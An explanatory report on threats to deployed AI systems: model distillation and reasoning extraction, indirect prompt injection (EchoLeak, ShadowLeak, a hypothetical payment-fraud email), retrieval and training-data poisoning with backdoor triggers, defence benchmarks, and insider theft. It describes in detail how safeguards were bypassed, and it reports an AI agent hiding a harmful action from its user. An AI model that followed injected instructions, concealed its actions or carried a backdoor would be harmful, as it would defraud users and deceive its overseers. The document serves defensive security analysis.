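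In its February post, Anthropic attributes the campaigns based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check these claims because Anthropic summarises the evidence without reproducing it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the same post to argue for chip export controls.

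The US government has since backed the accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and judge that the Chinese government probably knew. Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and R1 in early 2025. The agencies may mean later versions.

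The accused companies had given no official response by 19 July 2026, according to *В Китае отвергли обвинения в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-технологий* (Воробьева, 2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report. The Chinese government has responded several times. In July, after a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, a foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). In September, the commerce ministry called the agencies' advisory baseless. Its statement describes distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American ones (translated in National Law Review, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*). The ministry also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese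 models (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*).

The ministry has a point about the technique. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* cites OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to training xAI's models on OpenAI's outputs. But the ministry's argument is no defense against the allegations of fake identities and stolen credentials, because using those would be wrong whatever the attacker did with the outputs.

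### What a distilled copy lacks

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims in copying a model. An attacker who wants *accuracy* tries to match the target's performance in some domain, while one who wants *fidelity* tries to match its output on every input. Distillation suits the attacker who wants accuracy. The student learns to behave like the teacher on the kinds of prompt the attacker collected, but may differ elsewhere. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights or training data, and its own size and earlier training limit what it can learn. It may learn the teacher's mistakes. A student distilled from the insurer's rented model would not be connected to the policy database or the payment function.

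Anthropic says the teacher's safeguards don't transfer either. This is plausible because filters run in software outside the model, so a student can't learn them from permitted answers, and it will learn refusals only if the attacker leaves them in the training data. However, Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can gain biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either subject. It gives no figures, so the size of the effect is impossible to judge.

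It is also unclear how much distillation has helped the accused companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of the companies' development strategy, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale mainly shows how much the companies wanted the data. Measuring how much the data helped would require a comparison with similar models trained without it.

### Telling a distiller from a customer

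Providers can withhold a model's reasoning from paying customers, though not its answers. Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning, and its API returns a coded reference, called a thinking signature, in place of the full text. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Altering the messages that come before the reasoning was a common way to extract it, and Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from doing so.

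Account checks make access more expensive. Anthropic has tightened verification for the educational, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters used most, and can require proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse. Resellers respond by using false identities, stolen cards and internet connections that appear to belong to private homes. Some laboratories don't need accounts. SenseTime, another Chinese company in Anthropic's report, bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude.

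Rate limits work poorly against traffic spread across this many accounts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds, and a legitimate business with an automated claims system could easily send as many. A lower limit would inconvenience that business, while Alibaba could open more accounts. Anthropic also bills for queries it blocks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. This should deter attackers who pay for their own queries, but the owner of a stolen key could be billed for the attacker's.

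Detection therefore depends on patterns across many queries. Anthropic's February post gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any company might send this prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the agencies' advisory, such as use around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum. A legitimate overnight job could produce either. Attackers also divide their traffic among several providers, so the agencies want providers to compare what they see.

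Some hostile queries come from real customers. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own users' requests to Claude, showed those users Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. The users were doing ordinary work and thought they were using a Chinese model. A filter that examined only the text of such a request would have no basis for blocking it.

When a provider suspects distillation but can't prove it, the agencies suggest making the answers less useful for training. Help Net Security reports that their suggestions include limiting the depth of reasoning, making the style inconsistent, and routing the suspect's queries to a weaker model without notice. If the suspicion is wrong, a legitimate customer unknowingly pays for a worse product.

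Anthropic reports the most encouraging figures. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to company figures in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the classifier involved wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate traffic. If that rate applies to individual requests, a million innocent ones would produce fewer than 1,000 false alarms. The reduction is harder to verify, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and a campaign that passed for normal use before and after the change would be missing from both totals.

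Attackers can also switch to a less protected model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to distil cyber skills from Fable, which has strong cyber safeguards, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. Zhipu later released GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that a US government centre assessed it as the most cyber-capable open-weights model to date.

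## What can an attacker do through data the system reads or learns from?

Marta needs an account with the model's developer to carry out most attacks on the model itself. She can reach the claims assistant without one, because the insurer's software will fetch her text and pass it to the model. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the attacker in such cases is a third party, and the person harmed is often the legitimate user. An attacker can also plant text where a developer will collect it as training data. This takes longer to work, but it changes the model for everyone who uses it.

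### From a letter to a payment

Suppose Marta emails the claims mailbox in March about a scratched door. She includes a paragraph, worded as a note for claims staff, saying that payments for repairs at a certain garage now go to a new bank account, which is actually hers. The insurer could stop the email on arrival with an input filter, a classifier that looks for text meant to instruct a model. But honest customers also send requests and bank details, so a strict filter would block ordinary emails. If the filter lets Marta's email through, the software files it with the other correspondence.

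In June, another customer of the same garage reports a broken mirror. Retrieval software commonly turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects, and fetches the passages closest to the new request. Marta's email mentions the garage, so the software may retrieve it alongside the customer's policy. A database rule could prevent this by returning only correspondence from the customer whose claim is open. Ordinary code would enforce the rule, so no wording in Marta's email could bypass it.

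Without that rule, the model receives Marta's note alongside the system prompt and may treat it as an instruction. Training that favours the system prompt makes this less likely, and operators can also mark retrieved text as untrusted, but neither measure is certain to work. Microsoft's version of marking is called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

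If the model does follow the instruction, its output calls the payment function with €280 and Marta's account number. The assistant has permission to make payments, which Marta lacks. Whatever the model outputs, the payment code could refuse any account that doesn't match the customer's policy record, or hold the payment until a person approves it.

The assistant may then tell the customer that the claim is settled, without mentioning the new account. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of concealment through a public competition. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, attackers had to use a marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary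 of urgent mail. The insurer could make concealment harder by having the payment system, rather than the model, send customers the amount paid and the account that received it.

Attackers may also have aims other than theft. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected instructions for a model to do a slow task before every answer, or not to use its search tool. They also describe a possible email worm, in which an assistant with access to an address book sends the malicious message to everyone in it.

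### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. They named it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Only an organisation's employees can use its Copilot, but an outsider can add text to the data it reads by emailing an employee.

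For the attack to work, according to Reddy and Gujral (2025) in *EchoLeak*, an email had to get past ordinary spam filters, an employee had to have Copilot switched on, and Copilot had to be able to read both outside mail and internal files. The employee also had to ask a question that made Copilot retrieve the email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how Aim's researchers made retrieval more likely. They wrote one long email with sections on different workplace topics, such as leave and the induction of new staff, and repeated the instructions in each. After Copilot split the email into passages, many different questions could match one of them.

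Aim calls this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, cites an Aim co-founder as saying that Copilot scans emails in the background. In Ravia's more technical account, Copilot retrieves the email when answering a question, so the attacker would have had to wait for a suitable question.

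The attack got past four safeguards:

- Microsoft's injection classifier missed the instructions because they addressed the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
- Copilot deleted outside links from its answers, but failed to recognise a less common way of writing them. The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information it could see into such a link.
- Copilot's filter also missed images written in this way. Browsers load images automatically, so the request for the image could carry the information out without a click.
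- The browser would load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, and the researchers used it as a relay.

The email also told the recipient not to mention it, so Copilot left it out of its sources. Of the defenses that failed, only the classifier depended on interpreting language. The others were conventional web security measures, and a stricter link filter or list of approved addresses would have blocked this route for taking data out even with the model fooled.

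According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history, documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's name. There is no public evidence that anyone used it against a real target. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw was fixed before it affected customers, and Aim knew of no victims. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA recorded exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure. Outsiders can't easily confirm that no one was attacked, because Microsoft ran the service and the employee would have noticed little during an attack.

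Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and completed the repair that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from outside mail, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's answers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The scores differ because Microsoft counts the attack as crossing a security boundary and slightly affecting the integrity of data.

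Similar flaws came before and after. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 email attack on the same product, in which Copilot collected data from the inbox and hid it as invisible characters in a link that the user still had to click. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers ShadowLeak, which used an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool find sensitive messages and send them to an attacker's address. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own network might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed that flaw in August 2025.

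Willison (2025) calls the combination behind these attacks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The claims assistant has all three, through its database, its mailbox and its replies. Removing any one would prevent this kind of theft, but removing access to private data would not stop Marta's payment fraud, which doesn't need it.

### Poisoning the documents a model retrieves

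An attacker can also mislead a model with false information, without giving it any instructions. Vassilev and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants text in a retrieval database so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer to particular questions. Another attack, Phantom, can do this with a single document. The planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the software to retrieve it, and must then lead the model to the attacker's answer.

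If the insurer collected repair prices from the web, Marta could publish an inflated price list for a rare car. A filter that looks for instructions would not catch the list, because it contains none. The insurer would be better protected if it limited which sites can supply prices, recorded where each document came from, and compared unusual figures with a second source. If someone notices the list, deleting it ends the attack.

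### Poisoning what a model learns

Deleting a document doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Developers take much of their training text from the public web, which no single organisation controls. Vassilev and colleagues note that some datasets are only lists of links to files on other people's servers.

An attacker could poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens with 250 documents, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%, which made large models look fairly safe. For a model of this size, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

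The researchers tried to create a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, generally on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

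They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of *n* tokens it is

**exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))**

where *p* is the probability a model gives each token after the ones before it. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The larger models' extra clean text had not diluted the poison.

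In a cheaper experiment, the researchers resumed training an existing model, Pythia 6.9B, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. In the Llama tests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

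Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether complex ones, such as making an agent misuse a tool in a particular situation, would need more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the safety training done before release. In the Pythia experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The finding that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow is well supported up to 13 billion parameters, but applying it to much larger models is an extrapolation.

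The fine-tuning result matters most to an insurer that trains a model on its own claims, because even a large archive might not protect the model from a few hundred bad examples. In Souly and colleagues' tests, however, the attacker supplied both the request and the model's answer. Marta writes only the letters, and the insurer's staff write the replies, so she would find that attack harder to copy.

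Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears. Developers can filter the data before training, search the finished model for hidden behaviour, and keep cryptographic records of where data came from. Developers have one advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned data first and can't change it when a developer inspects it with a new method.

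### How well do defences against injection hold up?

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks gives little evidence of how it will perform against an attacker who studies it and rewrites the attack. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies of such adaptive attackers. Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight of the indirect injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. Nasr and colleagues reported success rates above 90% against twelve defences, including some meant to stop jailbreaks.

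Recent tests of agents that use web pages had similar results. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), malicious pop-ups compromised one agent protected by a defence called SnapGuard in 15.9% of cases. After the researchers adapted the pop-ups to the defence, the rate rose to 80.6%. Even the best defence tested on that agent let 74.1% of the adapted attacks through.

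*CounterSteer* (2026) compares several kinds of defence against the same adaptive attacker. The attacker had six rounds to improve each attack on agents built on two openly released models.

| Defence | How it works | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.3% | 73.0% |
| PromptGuard-2 | Filters input | 52.7% | 67.0% |
| PIGuard | Filters input | 16.6% | 36.0% |
| Prompt sandwich | Repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | 48.9% | No figure |
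| SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 16.0% | No figure |
| CounterSteer | Alters the model's internal activations | 17.5% | 18.8% |

The percentages are the attacker's success rates. The two filters differ so much that knowing a product uses an "input filter" is little help in judging how much protection it gives. Protection also depends on the model behind the filter. With PIGuard on Qwen3-30B, the attacker's success rate was 77.1% on banking tasks, which are the closest to an insurer's, and this was higher than the average across all tasks. CounterSteer, the paper's own proposal, did much worse on a third model, from the Llama family, where it reduced the rate only from 37.7% to 30.7%.

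Filters can also fail by removing too much. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that deletes suspicious passages from a document before the model answers questions about it. An attacker who knew exactly how the filter worked succeeded 4.8% of the time on ordinary documents and 23.2% on longer ones. Attacks on the ordinary documents succeeded less often against two rival defences, but those defences effectively discarded the text, and the model then answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly.

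Training has made the leading commercial models much better at resisting these attacks. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which tool call they had to produce, so the researchers regard these rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. But the rates are averages that include many poor attempts. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, so an attacker can gain a lot by developing attacks against a strong model first.

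Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a very strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. Repeated attempts raised the success rate to 33.6% after ten tries and 63% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those figures would have been 38% and 99%. The measured rates were probably lower because some test cases were much harder to break than others.

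The newest attack success rates are lower. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. On the same benchmark, the rate within fifteen attempts was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Anthropic's published results carry over to insurance claims, an insurer could reduce its risk considerably by choosing a different model.

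The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights another result, in which no attack on an Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. The headline overstates this result. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

**Designs that separate untrusted text from tool permissions** don't depend on the model recognising an attack. The insurer could have one model, with no tools, read each email and fill in a form with the claim number, date and amount. Ordinary code would check the form, and a second model would handle the claim without seeing the email. Microsoft's FIDES uses a related approach, information-flow control. It labels data by how far it is trusted, carries the labels over to anything derived from it, and blocks sensitive actions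 that depend on untrusted data.

Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model never to follow commands inside them. This separation still depends on the model following that instruction.

Tests of real separation are encouraging, though there are fewer of them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examines Progent, which runs outside the model and applies a policy to its tool calls. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time on average. In tasks using the messaging service Slack, where 58% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, the rate was 4.2%. The standard attack succeeded more often overall than the adaptive one, at 4.2%, and a real attacker would have used it, so 2.6% is too low an estimate. The researchers wrote only one adaptive template by hand, and they call the contrast with defences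 inside the model suggestive.

Code can also check what leaves the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against direct attacks, in which a user tries to extract protected text. None got past an output filter in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, though the strongest lasted between 247 and 277 rounds. An output filter of this kind would not stop Marta's payment, because the payment discloses nothing.

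Attacks are hardest to block when the injected request is for something the assistant might properly do. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests whether a proposed tool call follows from the user's request or from outside text, and it limited adaptive attackers to a success rate of 6.6% on a Gemini model and 9.8% on a Llama model. In every attack that succeeded, the injected goal looked like a plausible step in the user's task. Paying €280 for a car repair is such a step for the claims assistant. Strict separation would prevent Marta's email from changing the account number, but she could still enter a false amount on the form. The insurer would need evidence of the damage to catch her.

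## What can an insider do that an outsider cannot?

Marta has to get a model to pay her, whereas Daniel can rewrite the model's instructions or raise the payment ceiling himself. An outsider wanting the same power would have to break into the insurer's network, acquire an administrator's permissions and avoid attention while using them. Daniel's job already gives him the access and the permissions, and much of what he might do as an attacker looks like ordinary work. He also knows which systems matter and who checks them, unlike someone who had only stolen his password.

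### Malice, carelessness and recruitment

Malicious insiders intend to do harm or enrich themselves at the organisation's expense. Careless insiders intend neither, but they can do just as much damage by misdirecting a file or making an untested change. Recruited or coerced insiders act for someone else because they are paid or threatened. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, Abouammo and a colleague at Twitter obtained private information about users, including dissidents, and gave it to Saudi officials. Prosecutors also accused him of giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official. A jury convicted him in 2022.

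An insider's access depends on their job, whatever their motive. The examples below are hypothetical, and few employees would have all five kinds of access.

| Access to | A malicious insider might | A careless insider might | A recruited or coerced insider might |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copy the model to sell it | Leave a copy in badly secured storage | Copy the model for a rival or a government |
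| System prompt | Add an exception for friends' claims | Break a payment rule with a clumsy edit | Pass the prompt to fraudsters looking for gaps |
| Training code | Plant a backdoor | Install a compromised library | Plant a flaw that somebody else designed |
| Logs | Delete the record of a fraud | Paste customers' letters into an outside service | Look up a named person |
| Unreleased research | Take it to a new company | Discuss it on a train | Answer a contact's questions over several months |

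Of these, Daniel can reach only the system prompt and the logs.

An insider needs read permission to steal data from a system and write permission to tamper with it, and many employees have only one of the two for any given system. Theft and tampering also need different controls. Software that detects large transfers out of the network would miss Daniel's one-sentence edit to the prompt, because the edit sends nothing out. Having a colleague review every change would catch the edit but wouldn't stop an engineer from copying a file, which involves no change to review.

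### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than two thousand pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another.

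ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that the indictment alleges he copied the contents of files into Apple's Notes application, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Monitoring software often recognises a confidential file by its name, its type or a fingerprint of its contents. A PDF made from a note matches none of these, even if it contains every word of the original.

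The stolen pages described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The Justice Department's list includes no model weights. With weights, Ding could have run a finished model at once, but newer models would soon have overtaken it. Infrastructure designs could help a company train many models, but only after it had found the engineers, money and factories to build the machines. Ding's company understated this work when it wrote in a document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

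Google noticed the uploads in December 2023, more than eighteen months after the first one, when it received an alert about some of the files. An internal investigator questioned Ding on 8 December. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Former Google engineer stole confidential AI information for Chinese company, feds say* (2024), Ding said he had uploaded the files as examples of his work and assured Google that he wasn't planning to leave. Within a week he had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. He resigned on 26 December, and Google soon learned that he had presented his own company at an investor conference. FBI agents searched his home in January and found more than 500 of the files in an account.

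The Justice Department says that Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would put the download after the interview. Cancelling his work permissions on the day of the interview wouldn't have prevented it, because the files were already in his personal account.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was zero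 to six months, which the judge considered too low (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The fine was $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

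Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) covers the closing arguments). If that is right, Google lost control of its secrets but may have suffered little commercial harm. The case still raises doubts about relying on detection. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding went on copying for nearly a year. A more careful thief might never have come to court, so known cases probably make insiders look clumsier than they are.

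The case is also a reason to base controls on what insiders can access rather than on their motives. After a long investigation and an eleven-day trial, a jury and a judge disagreed about whom Ding meant to benefit, so a security team at Google could hardly have determined his motive in 2022.

### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. A judge has set the trial for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

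The criminal complaint alleges that Alfozan hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI staff found it around 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* reports that Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room, but that cameras recorded him near it several times. The complaint also alleges that he asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, calendars, executives' whereabouts and meetings with outside partners. An outsider would have had to hack the company or watch the building to learn the same things.

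OpenAI then put a camera in the room. According to the Associated Press report in Mint, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the FBI says the camera recorded Alfozan entering and checking behind the television. The complaint alleges that he had left a second recorder in an unattended bag elsewhere in the building. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

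Prosecutors have since alleged that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* says that, according to the complaint, investigators believe the device was installed around 28 September, two days before it was discovered. Two days is too short for 160 hours of audio, so if both claims are correct, he must have made most of the recordings earlier or with other equipment.

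Alfozan's lawyers portray him as an over-curious tinkerer and say the government has offered no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), relaying CNBC, reports that their motion for his release said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" to support the theory that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors answered that the motion wrongly assumed the investigation was over. They also point to his contacts with the Saudi communications minister and his questions about OpenAI's dealings with the kingdom. National Herald noted in October that the authorities had not publicly established any foreign government's involvement.

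Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October and questioned the Saudi consulate's offer to put up the full bond. On 24 November he allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, of which Alfozan was to pay half and three friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

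A recorder like this could capture plans and research results that nobody has written down, but never a model's weights. Software that monitors file transfers would not detect the recording.

### Why tampering can be harder to find

Daniel's edit to the system prompt would take effect with the next claim. It would also be fairly easy to find, because the prompt is plain text that a colleague can compare with last week's version.

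Suppose instead that the insurer fine-tunes a model on its own claims, and Daniel prepares the training examples. Unlike Marta, he could carry out the fine-tuning attack that Souly and colleagues tested, because he controls the answers in the training examples as well as the requests. He could add a few hundred claims that contain an unusual phrase and pair each with an approval. He would know which checks the data had to pass, and he might run them himself. If the attack worked, the finished model would approve any claim containing the phrase.

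Nobody can read such a rule off the weights, which are billions of numbers with no labels. Testing every possible phrase is hopeless too. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of five-token phrases is

**32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²**

Trying every phrase would take about a billion years at a million tests a second. Defenders have better methods, such as searching the training data for odd repetitions, but none guarantees success.

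A hash would not help either. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and comparing fingerprints reveals any change made after the insurer approved the model, but the approved model already contains the backdoor. The training job ran at the scheduled time, on the usual machines, under the account of the person responsible for running it. If a colleague noticed the strange examples, Daniel could call them a mistake.

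Theft more often leaves a distinct event to look for than a backdoor does, such as an upload to an unfamiliar account. Ding's copies were still in his account when the FBI arrived. But theft can also be harder to discover. An engineer who remembers a training technique and describes it to a new employer leaves no record, while a backdoor stays in the model, where a better inspection method might find it a year later.

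### How the controls work

The simplest control is to give fewer people access. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person with access independently had a 0.1% chance of abusing it in a given year. The chance of at least one abuse would be about 63% with a thousand people and 5% with fifty. Many researchers only need to run a model and see its answers, so a developer can let them query it without letting them download the weights. The people who keep full access could still abuse it, and they are likely to be the ones who know the system best.

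Two-person approval closes part of that gap. The deployment software would refuse to install Daniel's change to the prompt until a colleague had approved it. The approval should be a digital signature on the exact text, so that any later alteration invalidates it. The same rule can apply to exporting weights or changing training data. Two-person approval fails if the colleague colludes or signs without reading. Prosecutors said that Ding had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China, to make it look as if he were at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A colleague could easily approve a change as a similar favour.

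Administrators can usually edit the logs on the machines they run, so a log that is any use against Daniel has to be out of his hands. One method links the entries in a chain. For each new entry *mₜ*, the software computes a fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

**hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, mₜ)**

Here *H* is a hash function. If Daniel deletes entry 500, the later fingerprints no longer match. He could recompute them all if he controlled the log server, so the software also sends the latest fingerprint every few minutes to a machine someone else administers. An auditor who compares the log with those fingerprints will see that the history has changed. Daniel could still switch logging off before he acts, but the log would show a gap. A full copy of the log on the second machine would also preserve the entry he wanted to hide.

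Logs don't prevent attacks by themselves, and they help only if someone reads them. In the OpenAI case, investigators cited camera footage and queries to the productivity tool only after staff had found the recorder.

Separation of knowledge means that no single employee knows or holds enough to do serious damage alone. A developer can encrypt its stored weights with a key *k* and split the key into two parts, so that

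**k = a ⊕ b**

Here *a* is a random string of bits, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. One administrator holds *a* and another holds *b*. Neither part alone reveals anything about the key. The protection ends when the model runs, because the serving machine must then hold the decrypted weights in memory, where whoever administers the machine can read them.

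Access to research is harder to split. Ding took information ranging from chips to the software that coordinates them, and narrower permissions might have reduced what he took. But people who design software for a supercomputer need to know a lot about its chips. Separation also tends to weaken near the top of a company because executives hear from every team, so a microphone hidden in their conference room would be especially damaging.

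Departure checks cancel a leaver's accounts, recover equipment and review what the person has copied. They are aimed at people like Anthony Levandowski, who went from Google's self-driving car project to Uber. Prosecutors at the US Department of Justice said he "took a trade secret on his way out the door", and he received an 18-month sentence. A review of Ding's last month at Google would have missed most of his copying, which had ended in the spring, so a useful review has to go back a year or two. It should also begin as soon as an investigator has grounds for concern. Less than a week before he bought his ticket, Ding was still assuring Google that he would stay.

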